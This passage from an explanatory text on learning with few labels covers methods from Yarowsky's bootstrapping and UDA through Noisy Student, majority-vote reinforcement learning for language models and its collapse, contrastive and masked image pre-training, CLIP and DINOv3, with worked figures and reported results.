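Such a program can confirm its own errors. Suppose a few of the first sentences are about the working life of a nuclear plant. Because they contain the seed word "life", the program labels them as vegetation and learns to treat "nuclear" as a sign of that sense. It then mislabels every other sentence about a nuclear plant, and each one strengthens the rule. Repeating the process can't expose the mistake, because the program checks its rules only against its own labels. As a safeguard, Yarowsky used the fact that an English word nearly always keeps the same sense throughout a document. If most uses of "plant" in an article are labelled as factories, the program relabels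 the rest to match.

Neural networks have the same problem when they train on their own predictions. To learn anything new, a self-training system needs information that its own guesses don't contain.

### Matching a review to its paraphrase

Consistency training gets that information from people's knowledge of which changes to an example leave its answer the same: a tilted photograph of a frog still shows a frog. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, built a method around this idea, known as UDA. It minimises a loss with two parts:

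loss = −ln p(correct answer | labelled example) + λ · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̂) )

The first part is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over the labelled examples. In the second part, x is an unlabelled example, x̂ is an altered copy of it, and λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count (usually 1). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

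KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · ln(p/q), summed over the possible answers

Suppose the model gives an unlabelled review probabilities of 0.8 for "favourable" and 0.2 for "unfavourable", but gives its paraphrase 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139, or about 0.09. It falls to 0.03 if the paraphrase's probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, and to zero if they change to 0.8 and 0.2. If the paraphrase's probabilities were instead 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence would be 0.83. During each training step, the developers hold the prediction for the original fixed, so only the prediction for the paraphrase changes.

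A model could also bring the second part to zero by giving every review the same probabilities. The labelled reviews prevent this, because a model that always outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on each of them.

Earlier consistency methods altered their examples only slightly, such as by adding random noise to the pixels. Xie and colleagues used the stronger alterations that already worked best in supervised learning. For text they used back-translation, a technique from machine translation in which one system translates a review into French and another translates it back into English. Both systems choose words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choices are. At a temperature of 0, a review gets the same accurate paraphrase every time, while at 1 the paraphrases vary but are barely readable. Settings between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best.

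For photographs they used RandAugment, which applies two operations to each picture, chosen at random from a list of 15 that includes rotating the picture, changing its contrast, inverting its colours and blanking out a patch. Each operation has a random strength and an even chance of taking effect.

UDA's error rate depended heavily on how it altered the pictures. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and the rest of the training set unlabelled, the error rate was 16.17% when UDA only cropped and flipped the pictures, 6.42% when it blanked out patches, and 5.29% with RandAugment. The same unlabelled pictures became far more useful when the developers supplied better knowledge of which changes leave a picture's category the same.

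### What 20 labels could do on IMDb

UDA's most quoted result comes from the IMDb film reviews. With 20 labelled reviews, it reached an error rate of 4.20%, against 4.32% for the best earlier system, which had used all 25,000 labels. The difference is only 30 of the 25,000 test reviews, but it is remarkable that UDA matched the record with 1/1,250 as many labels.

The 20 labels had a lot of help. Xie and colleagues ran the experiment from four starting points, with and without the consistency loss:

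| Starting point | Error with 20 labels alone | Error with UDA added |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| BERT-base | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| BERT-large | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| BERT-large, trained further on unlabelled reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

A network that starts from random weights learns very little from 20 labelled reviews, and its error is not far below the 50% expected from guessing. UDA improves it a good deal, but it still misclassifies one review in four. BERT's pre-training on books and Wikipedia helps much more. When BERT is also trained to predict masked words in film reviews, it classifies 93.5% of the test reviews correctly with only 20 labels and no UDA. Adding UDA removes about a third of the remaining errors.

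The result relied on other labels too. The translation systems had learned from English sentences paired with human French translations, which are a kind of label for a different task. Xie and colleagues also tried several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, and choosing among such settings normally takes more than 20 labelled examples. A semi-supervised method had also set the earlier record.

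UDA did as well on other two-way choices. With 20 labels, it reduced the error in telling favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones from 12.17% to 3.50%. It hardly helped to predict the exact number of stars, from one to five. With 2,500 labelled Yelp reviews and the best BERT, the error fell from 32.39% to 32.08%, while BERT-large trained on all 650,000 labels had an error of 29.32%. A paraphrase can easily make a four-star review sound like a three-star one, so the method's assumption may be weaker here.

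The star ratings also show how easily a network memorises a small labelled set. To slow this down, Xie and colleagues left a labelled review out of the loss whenever the model already gave the right answer with more than a certain probability, and they raised that limit as training went on. They tested this on Yelp's five-star task with 2,500 labelled and six million unlabelled reviews. For a network that started from random weights, the error was 41.35% with this method and 50.81% without it. Training without the unlabelled reviews gave an error of 50.80%, so they helped this network only when the method was used.

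### Photographs and confidence thresholds

On CIFAR-10, UDA's error rate with 4,000 labels was 5.29%, close to the 5.36% that the same network achieved with all 50,000. But that supervised network had trained only on cropped and flipped pictures. With RandAugment, its error fell to 4.23%, so the other 46,000 labels still lowered the error by about a percentage point. A much larger network brought UDA's error down to 2.7%.

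On ImageNet, a harder test, Xie and colleagues kept the labels of 10% of the training photographs and used the rest without labels. A standard network, ResNet-50, reached a top-1 accuracy of 55.09% when trained on the labelled photographs alone. Altering those photographs with RandAugment raised accuracy by almost four points, to 58.84%, and applying the consistency loss to the unlabelled ones raised it by about ten more, to 68.78%. When all of ImageNet's labels were available, 1.3 million extra unlabelled photographs from elsewhere added only 0.6 points, raising accuracy from 78.43% to 79.05%.

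In the 10% experiment, many of the model's predictions were too uncertain to be worth copying, so Xie and colleagues ignored any photograph for which no category reached a probability of 0.5. They sharpened the remaining predictions. MixMatch, which Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues at Google published in 2019, also sharpens predictions. It averages the predictions for two altered copies of a picture, squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. It then trains on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, MixMatch had an error rate of 11.08%, compared with 8.76% for UDA and 36.03% for an older consistency method.

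FixMatch (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) kept only the parts of earlier methods that seemed necessary. The model classifies a slightly shifted or flipped picture. If it gives some category a probability of at least 0.95, that category becomes the pseudo-label, and the model must predict it from a heavily altered copy of the same picture. Otherwise the picture doesn't contribute to that training step. A picture of a frog that scores 0.80 at first may score 0.96 after more training and contribute then. FixMatch reached an error of 5.07% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and an accuracy of about 71.5% on ImageNet with 10% of the labels, almost three points above UDA.

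The threshold keeps out many wrong labels, but a model can still assign a probability of 0.95 to a wrong one. Consistency methods also depend on early predictions from a partly trained network.

### A stricter test of semi-supervised learning

A year before UDA, Oliver, Odena and colleagues at Google Brain questioned whether the field was measuring progress properly. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), they rebuilt the leading methods on one network and ran 1,000 trials to find good settings for each method and for the purely supervised baseline. The baseline improved the most. An earlier paper had reported that a simple consistency method reduced the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new comparison, the same method reduced it from 20.26% to 16.37%, which suggests that most of the published gain had come from a poorly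 tuned baseline.

Other ways of coping with few labels did just as well. The best semi-supervised method had an error of 13.13%, while a larger, carefully regularised network trained without unlabelled pictures had 13.4%. When the original network trained first on ImageNet's labelled pictures, shrunk to CIFAR's size, its error was 12.09%. The error was 12.91% when Oliver and colleagues removed the 252 ImageNet categories that resembled CIFAR's. Training on ImageNet first did not work for photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like ImageNet's pictures.

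Oliver and colleagues also tested unlabelled data that didn't match the task. The classifier had to recognise six animals, with 400 labels for each, and the unlabelled pictures came from four categories, some of which were vehicles. As the share of vehicles rose, the methods got worse, and some did worse than the network trained without unlabelled pictures. A classifier trained only on animals has to label a truck as some kind of animal. They did not retune the methods for this experiment, so the results may somewhat exaggerate the harm.

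Their last complaint was about the validation set, the labelled examples developers use to compare settings. In the usual experiment with house numbers, researchers train on 1,000 labels and choose their settings with 7,000 others, but anyone who really had 8,000 labels would train on most of them. Measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 examples by a standard statistical bound, and many competing methods were less than a point apart.

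UDA addresses the complaint about baselines. Xie and colleagues used the same network and procedure as Oliver and colleagues, and UDA's error of 5.29% is so far below 20.26%, 13.4% and 12.09% that tuning the baselines would probably not close the gap. They also combined UDA with pre-training, as Oliver and colleagues had suggested, and reported results for five sizes of labelled set.

The question of mismatched data is only partly settled. The unlabelled pictures in the CIFAR-10 experiments and the 10% experiment on ImageNet all belong to the right categories. When Xie and colleagues used outside photographs, they first picked those a classifier placed most confidently in an ImageNet category. This sensibly avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that the method can tolerate mismatched data. The 20-label results do little to address the concern about validation sets.

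### Noisy Student and the ImageNet record

Later in 2019 Qizhe Xie, UDA's first author, returned to old-fashioned self-training with a separate teacher. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, observed that consistency methods worked less well at the scale of ImageNet, because the model copies its own poor predictions early in training. A teacher that has finished training on 1.3 million labelled photographs makes better pseudo-labels from the start. The loop has four steps:

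1. Train a teacher on the labelled photographs.
2. Let the teacher predict the category of each unlabelled photograph, and keep its full list of probabilities as the pseudo-label.
3. Train a student, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets of photographs together, with noise.
4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

Noise allows the student to become more accurate than its teacher. If the student received the same clean photograph and had the same weights, it would already match the pseudo-labels, and training would have nothing to correct. In Noisy Student, the teacher receives clean photographs and uses its whole network. The student receives photographs distorted by RandAugment, with random parts of its network switched off, and is trained to reproduce the teacher's answer. In one experiment with 130 million unlabelled photographs, a mid-sized network's accuracy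 rose from 84.0% to 85.1%. Without noise on the unlabelled photographs, it reached only 84.3%.

To set the record, EfficientNet-B7, a network with 66 million parameters, supplied the guessed labels used to train EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million. This first L2 reached 87.6% accuracy. A second L2, trained with the first one's guesses, reached 88.1%, and a third, which used more unlabelled photographs per training step, reached 88.4%. Training an L2 took up to six days on 2,048 processor cores. The previous record was 86.4%, set by a network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs and their hashtags.

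Xie and colleagues split the gain over B7's supervised score of 85.0% into two parts: 0.5 points for the larger network and 2.9 for the method. But they also ran the method with B7 as both teacher and student, which allows a different split:

| Network | ImageNet labels only | With Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 85.5% | 88.4% |

In the other order, the method adds 1.9 points and the larger network then adds 1.5. The larger network gains little from its extra capacity when it is trained on only 1.3 million labelled photographs, and the smaller one can't learn everything in the unlabelled ones. About half a point comes from size alone, about two from the method alone, and the remaining point from combining them.

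The largest gains came on pictures unlike those in the usual test set. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that earlier networks got wrong, the Instagram network scored 61.0% and the final student 83.7%. The fairer comparison is with an L2 trained on ImageNet's labels alone, which scored 49.6%. In one photograph, that network mislabels a dragonfly near a dark lotus leaf as a bullfrog, while the student identifies it correctly. The student improved on the supervised L2 by 34 points on these hard pictures and by 2.9 on ordinary ones, which suggests that the standard test set understates what a network can learn from a wider range of photographs.

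The team selected the unlabelled photographs from JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images, and ignored their existing rough labels. A small network trained on ImageNet sorted the images, and the team kept those it classified with a probability above 0.3, up to 130,000 for each category. Where a category had too few, they duplicated some. This gave them 130 million images, of which 81 million were unique. ImageNet's labels therefore determined which photographs the student was trained on as well as how the teacher labelled them.

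The student gained almost as much from a small fraction of the unlabelled images. With a mid-sized network, using all 130 million raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.0%, while using a random sixteenth, about 8 million, raised it to 83.9%. A bigger network might have gained more from the remaining images.

One of the smaller experiments bears on the mismatch that Oliver and colleagues had worried about. The team trained students on photographs the teacher was unsure about, most of which probably belonged to no ImageNet category. These photographs could harm the student when the pseudo-label was only the teacher's top guess, but not when it was the full list of probabilities. With the full list, a picture of something unfamiliar might be labelled 8% lighthouse, 6% buoy and so on, so the student isn't trained to place it confidently in any one category.

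### After Noisy Student

*Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives the teacher feedback on the quality of its pseudo-labels, which Noisy Student does not. The student takes a training step on the pseudo-labels, and the developers measure how its loss on labelled photographs has changed. They then adjust the teacher to produce more of the pseudo-labels that helped. Teacher and student train side by side, and the final student reached 90.2% on ImageNet, again with photographs from JFT. Using labelled examples to check the guesses throughout training directly counters self-confirmed errors.

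Google also adapted Noisy Student for its search engine. In 2021 its engineers described a version called Semi-Supervised Distillation, which runs the teacher–student loop with large language models and then trains a small student fast enough to handle real queries.

The ImageNet record has since passed to models trained with more supervision. Google's CoCa reached 91.0% in 2022 after training on about 3 billion roughly labelled photographs and 1.8 billion with captions from the web. *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reported 92.4% for a network trained on images, video, audio, text and three-dimensional shapes, first by masked prediction and then on labelled tasks. That was the highest widely known score when Papers with Code, the website that ranked such results, closed in 2025. Nobody has kept an official ranking since, so a later model may have beaten it.

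### Language models that vote on their own answers

By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to improve language models' ability to solve mathematics problems. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable. The program needs the right answer for comparison, so this is supervised learning with one label per problem.

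*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model using its own most common answers as labels. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, and every solution that ends in it gets a reward of 1. TTRL stands for "test-time reinforcement learning", because the model practises on the test problems themselves, without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set. It did not improve on a test of graduate-level science (29.1% before, 27.7% after). On MATH-500, an even smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

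At the start of training, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the AIME problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 204, and that out of 100 solutions, 17 give 96, five give 204 and the other 78 are scattered among other wrong answers. The majority answer is 96, so 17 solutions wrongly get a reward of 1 and five wrongly get 0, but the other 78 correctly get 0. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward based on a wrong majority answer a "lucky hit", and regard such hits as a main reason why the method works.

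The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model is right 12.9% of the time, a program that gave every solution a reward of 0 would be correct for about 87% of them. It matters more whether the few solutions given a reward of 1 are correct. The model's majority votes became more accurate as the model improved. On one set of problems, a small Qwen model's average accuracy ended up more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote at the start.

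How much of the gain came from the votes is harder to say, because Qwen's models improve under almost any reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards of very different quality. Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH-500:

| What earns a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
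| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: the program hands out rewards at random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

The votes raised the score by only about six points more than random rewards did. This seems to be partly because Qwen learned in pre-training to work through problems by writing code, which it often does even though it can't run the code. Its solutions with code are more often right than those without. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of solutions with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

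*Spurious Rewards* explains that random rewards can have this effect because the training algorithm limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a limit of 20%, for example, a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Common habits therefore tend to grow and rare ones to shrink, even when the rewards carry no information.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contaminated training data for unreliable results of this kind, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that are not among Qwen's listed sources, and attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to a change in how widely the model spreads its probabilities.

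Results from other model families are better evidence that voting works. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards usually fail with Meta's Llama 3 and with OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute. Zuo and colleagues had also tested their method on Llama 3.1, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 48.6% to 63.7%. This gain of 15 points is much smaller than Qwen's 37, but voting probably accounts for a larger share of it.

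### When the votes go wrong

Rewarding agreement has the same flaw as UDA's consistency loss, and here there are no labelled examples to correct it. A model that answers "1" to every problem gets the full reward, because all its solutions agree.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers and tested it on competition problems it had not practised. At first it improved as fast as a model trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the other model's final performance. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward for matching the majority answer rose sharply. By the end, it responded to almost any problem with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer.

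Shafayat and colleagues found some ways to delay or avoid the collapse. A developer can stop training before it happens by labelling 1% of the problems (about 170 for DAPO) and testing the model on them. Taking all the votes from the original model and never updating them kept training stable and gave similar results. So did training only on the easiest third of the problems, even when these were chosen by how much the model's own answers agreed.

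*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with methods that reward a model for being confident. Performance rose and then collapsed with every method, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model. According to the paper's analysis, all such rewards make the model's most probable answer to each problem even more probable, whether or not it is right. This helps a model whose confident answers are mostly correct and harms other models.

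More votes can't repair that. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why with a problem that has two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer with probability ρ, the chance that a majority of m votes differs from the answer it favours is at most

e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

The majority of 301 votes will be wrong in less than 0.3% of cases if the model is right 60% of the time, but in more than 99.7% if it is right 40% of the time. Without outside information, nobody can tell from the votes whether the model is right 60% or 40% of the time.

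More unlabelled problems can even make results worse. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy when the model practised on just the 30 AIME problems. It soon settled on an answer to each and had nothing left to learn. Small sets were also safer in experiments by He and colleagues, even when all the answers the model initially favoured were wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation. With N problems, the pull towards the favoured answer to each problem weakens in proportion to 1/N, while a tendency shared by all the problems, such as a preference for one answer, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With enough problems, the shared tendency dominates. The paper also describes an exception, where sharpening on one problem carries over to others and more data stops causing collapse.

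Researchers have therefore begun to bring in checks from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check solutions, which can overturn a wrong answer that would otherwise gain votes in every round. He and colleagues had models verify their own solutions on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, and the models improved steadily without collapsing. They also describe methods that use ordinary text, in which the model reasons about the next word of a document and earns a reward for predicting it correctly, so the text supplies the answer.

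## Can a vision system learn from images alone?

FixMatch and Noisy Student made good use of unlabelled photographs, but both needed labelled ones to define the categories. BERT learned without labels by predicting hidden words, but for several years vision researchers had no equally good task for photographs.

*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains why hiding parts of the input works less easily with images than with text. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a network filling a gap can choose from a fixed vocabulary. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in these experiments, is 150,528 numbers on a continuous scale, with no units comparable to words. Photographs are also highly redundant. To restore a missing patch of clear sky, a network only has to copy the colour of the patches around it. Patches that contain an edge, such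 as the line between a roof and the sky, are much harder to guess.

Early researchers trained networks on puzzles, such as working out how far a picture had been turned or putting its shuffled pieces back in order (Scardecchia, 2025, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*). To measure what a network has learned from such a task, researchers usually use a linear probe, which means they freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on its outputs, normally with all of ImageNet's labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) lists a top-1 accuracy of 55.4% for a network trained to predict rotations. A network less than a third of that size reached about 76.5% with ordinary supervised training.

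### Contrastive learning with SimCLR

Chen and colleagues, who worked at Google, replaced the puzzle with a matching task. Their method, SimCLR, repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 4,096 photographs and make two altered copies, or views, of each by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it.
2. Pass all 8,192 views through the network, which turns each one into a vector of 2,048 numbers.
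3. Shorten each vector to 128 numbers with a small extra network, the projection head.
4. Adjust the weights so that each view's vector becomes more similar to its partner's and less similar to those of the other photographs.

For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is

loss = −ln [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ], summed over all views k except i

Here z is a shortened vector, and sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The developers choose the temperature τ. The formula is cross-entropy again, with the other views in the batch as the possible answers.

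Suppose the only candidates are the partner, with a similarity of 0.9, and three views of other photographs, with a similarity of 0.1 each. At a temperature of 1, the partner's probability is 2.46 / (2.46 + 3 × 1.11), or 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponents are 9 and 1 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The partner's probability rises to 8,103 / (8,103 + 3 × 2.72), or 0.999, and the loss falls to 0.001.

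A low temperature concentrates training on the wrong matches that score highest. If one of the three other photographs looks similar and scores 0.8, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 rises from 0.001 to 0.31, and training pushes that photograph away about 1,100 times as strongly as each of the other two. At a temperature of 1, the loss rises only from 0.85 to 1.03, and training pushes the similar photograph away only twice as strongly as each of the others.

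In Chen and colleagues' experiments, probe accuracy was 58.0% at a temperature of 1 and 64.4% at 0.1, but fell to 59.7% at 0.05. One possible reason for the drop is that some of the similar photographs the loss treats as mismatches show the same kind of object. A batch of 4,096 photographs contains about four from each ImageNet category, so the loss regularly pushes apart the representations of, for example, two photographs of frogs.

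The choice of alterations matters just as much. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour without learning anything about shapes. Distorting the colours blocks this shortcut. When Chen and colleagues raised the distortion from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength, SimCLR's probe accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

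Developers discard the projection head after training. The loss rewards the head for giving both views the same vector, so the head drops information about how they differ, some of which may be useful later. In one experiment, a classifier identified how far a picture had been rotated with 67.6% accuracy from the network's own output, but only 25.6% from the head's output, where guessing gives 25%.

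SimCLR needs large batches to get enough photographs for comparison, and Chen and colleagues trained it on up to 128 TPU cores. MoCo, which Facebook researchers had published a few months earlier, gets them more cheaply by keeping a queue of vectors from earlier batches. Those vectors would soon be out of date if they came from the network in training, which changes at every step. MoCo therefore computes them with a second network, whose weights θ′ slowly follow the weights θ of the first:

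θ′ ← m·θ′ + (1 − m)·θ

With m at 0.999, the second network moves a thousandth of the way towards the first at each step. MoCo's probe accuracy was 60.6%, below the 69.3% that SimCLR later reached with the same kind of network. But MoCo v2, which added SimCLR's projection head and stronger alterations, reached 71.1% with batches of only 256. SimCLR's lead over the original MoCo therefore seems to have come from the head and the alterations, and large batches were just one way to supply the comparisons.

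### Linear probes and 1% of the labels

A linear probe uses every ImageNet label, so it measures the quality of the network's outputs but is a poor measure of how many labels pre-training saves. To test that, researchers fine-tune the pre-trained network on 1% of the labels, or about 13 photographs per category. Chen and colleagues report both tests and include results for CPC v2, an earlier contrastive method from DeepMind. It cuts a photograph into patches and trains the network to distinguish the right neighbouring patch from wrong ones.

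| Training | Parameters | Linear probe (top-1) | 1% of labels (top-5) | 10% of labels (top-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 24 million | – | 48.4% | 80.4% |
| CPC v2, ResNet-50 | 24 million | 63.8% | – | – |
| CPC v2, ResNet-161 | 305 million | 71.5% | 77.9% | 91.2% |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 24 million | 69.3% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50, four times wider | 375 million | 76.5% | 85.8% | 92.6% |

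SimCLR's main result was that its widest network matched a supervised ResNet-50, but that network has about 16 times as many parameters. At equal size, SimCLR was about seven points behind.

Contrastive pre-training helped most when labels were very scarce. With 1% of the labels, pre-training the same ResNet-50 raised top-5 accuracy by 27 points over a supervised baseline that Chen and colleagues describe as carefully tuned. With 10%, the gain was seven points, and two semi-supervised methods, UDA (88.5%) and FixMatch (89.1%), did slightly better on the same network.

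SimCLRv2 combined the two approaches. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), Google researchers pre-trained a much larger network without labels, fine-tuned it on the few labels available, and then used it as a teacher to label the remaining photographs for a smaller student. With 1% of the labels, a ResNet-50 student reached a top-1 accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 25.4% for supervised training alone. With 10% of the labels it reached 77.5%, more than the same network achieves through standard supervised training on all of them. Some of the gain came from the larger teacher and from self-training.

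To test how well these networks work on other kinds of pictures, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the widest SimCLR network on 12 other datasets and compared it with an equally wide network pre-trained on ImageNet's labels. SimCLR was clearly better on five datasets, the supervised network was clearly better on two, and they tied on the other five. Pre-training made little difference on some datasets. For recognising car models, a network that started from random weights scored 91.3%, and SimCLR scored 92.1%. Pre-training helped much more on Caltech-101, a small collection of object photographs, where the scores were 72.5% and 94.1%.

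### Collapse, and how BYOL and DINO avoid it

Contrastive learning would be simpler, and would no longer push apart the vectors of different frog photographs, if the network only had to give two views of a photograph the same vector. But the network could then do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same vector, a failure researchers call collapse. SimCLR's loss prevents collapse because identical vectors would make the partner one of 8,191 equally good candidates, giving a loss of ln 8,191, or about 9.0.

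BYOL, which DeepMind published in 2020, avoids collapse without comparing different photographs. It uses two networks, called the online and target networks, which process different views of the same photograph. A small additional network, the predictor, takes the online network's output and predicts the target network's output. Training adjusts only the online network and the predictor. The target network's weights are a moving average of the online network's weights, as in MoCo.

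It isn't obvious why BYOL works, since a collapsed network would also get a perfect score. According to Scardecchia, the predictor is essential, and so is preventing training from adjusting the target directly. But the explanation he points to is an informal argument that assumes an ideal predictor. In practice, BYOL's linear probe reached 74.3% accuracy with a ResNet-50, five points above SimCLR.

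DINO, from Facebook in 2021, drops the predictor. Like Noisy Student, it has a teacher and a student, but its teacher learns without labels. The teacher's weights start out random and are then updated as a moving average of the student's. The teacher receives two large crops of a photograph. The student receives those and several small crops, and for each one it must match the teacher's output for a different crop. A small crop might show only a dog's ear, so to match the output for the whole dog, the student has to learn which parts belong together.

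Both networks convert their outputs into probabilities over a long list of categories that have no names or fixed meaning. DINO prevents collapse by changing the teacher's scores in two ways. Centring subtracts each category's recent average score, which stops the same category from scoring highest for every photograph. Sharpening divides the scores by a low temperature, which stops the teacher from giving all categories equal probabilities.

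Suppose two categories have average scores of 5.0 and 1.0, and one photograph scores 5.2 and 1.0. Without centring, the first category would get nearly all the probability, as it does for nearly every photograph. Centring subtracts the averages, leaving 0.2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, these scores would give the first category a probability of only 0.55. A temperature of 0.04 raises it to 0.993, which turns the photograph's small difference from the average into a clear target for the student.

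### Masked prediction arrives

The Vision Transformer, which Google introduced in 2020, made it easier to apply BERT's method to images. It cuts a picture into square patches and processes them the way a language Transformer processes tokens. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

*BEiT* (2021), from Microsoft, made up for images' lack of a vocabulary by using a separate, previously trained network to assign each image patch one of 8,192 codes. BEiT hides about 40% of the patches and learns to predict their codes, much as BERT predicts hidden tokens. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, its base-size model reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a model of the same size trained from scratch on the same labels.

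*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), from Facebook, went back to predicting pixels and dealt with redundancy by hiding far more of the picture. The method removes a random 75% of an image's 196 patches, leaving 49. Hiding only 15%, as BERT does with words, would leave about 3.4 of a hidden patch's four neighbours visible on average, and the network could fill the gap by extending their colours and textures. At 75%, only one of the four is visible on average, so the network has to infer what the object is likely to look like. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 54.6% with 10% of the patches hidden to 73.5% with 75% hidden.

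Hiding so much of each image also saves computation, because the large encoder processes only the visible patches. A small decoder, which the developers later discard, reconstructs the hidden ones. The largest masked autoencoder reached 87.8% accuracy after fine-tuning, the best result at the time for a model trained only on ImageNet images.

These networks depend much more on fine-tuning than contrastive ones do. At the standard resolution, the largest masked autoencoder scores 86.9% when fine-tuned but only 76.6% with a linear probe. Scardecchia explains that such methods tend to learn less about what a picture means. Restoring pixels requires detail about texture and colour, while a linear classifier needs outputs that already place pictures of the same thing close together.

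### Captions as a rival source

While these methods developed, OpenAI trained CLIP (2021) on pictures and their captions. Its contrastive loss pairs each picture with its caption instead of with a second view of the same picture. One network turns the picture into a vector, another does the same for the caption, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs collected from the web. This is weak supervision, because the captions were easy to collect from what people had already written for their own purposes, but they often describe the picture loosely.

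Training on captions also lets a system sort photographs into new categories using written descriptions. A user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a frog", and CLIP picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. A large version of CLIP reaches 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of its labelled examples. A network trained only on images can't do this, because its training doesn't connect pictures with words.

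Later systems applied the same idea at a larger scale. Google's SigLIP scores each picture-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Its successor SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both from 2025, were each trained on more than 40 billion pairs, counting repeats.

### DINOv3

Meta's *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt so far to compete with these systems using images alone. The researchers started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. Training on all of them would have meant many near-duplicates of popular subjects, so they built the training set from three parts.

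To build the largest part of the training set, the researchers used the earlier DINOv2 to turn each picture into a vector and grouped similar vectors into 200 million clusters. They grouped those into 8 million larger clusters, and repeated this until they had 25,000. They then drew evenly from the clusters to get 1.69 billion pictures, which gave rare subjects a better chance of appearing. For another part, they searched the pool for pictures resembling those in existing research datasets. They also added some datasets directly, including ImageNet, and one training batch in ten contained only ImageNet pictures.

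In shorter trial runs, image selection made a large difference on some tests. Compared with training on the raw pool, the full mixture raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 87.2%, and accuracy in identifying plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%. No person labelled pictures for this training, but human choices about which pictures belong in a dataset shaped it. Adding ImageNet's own pictures also probably helps on ImageNet's test.

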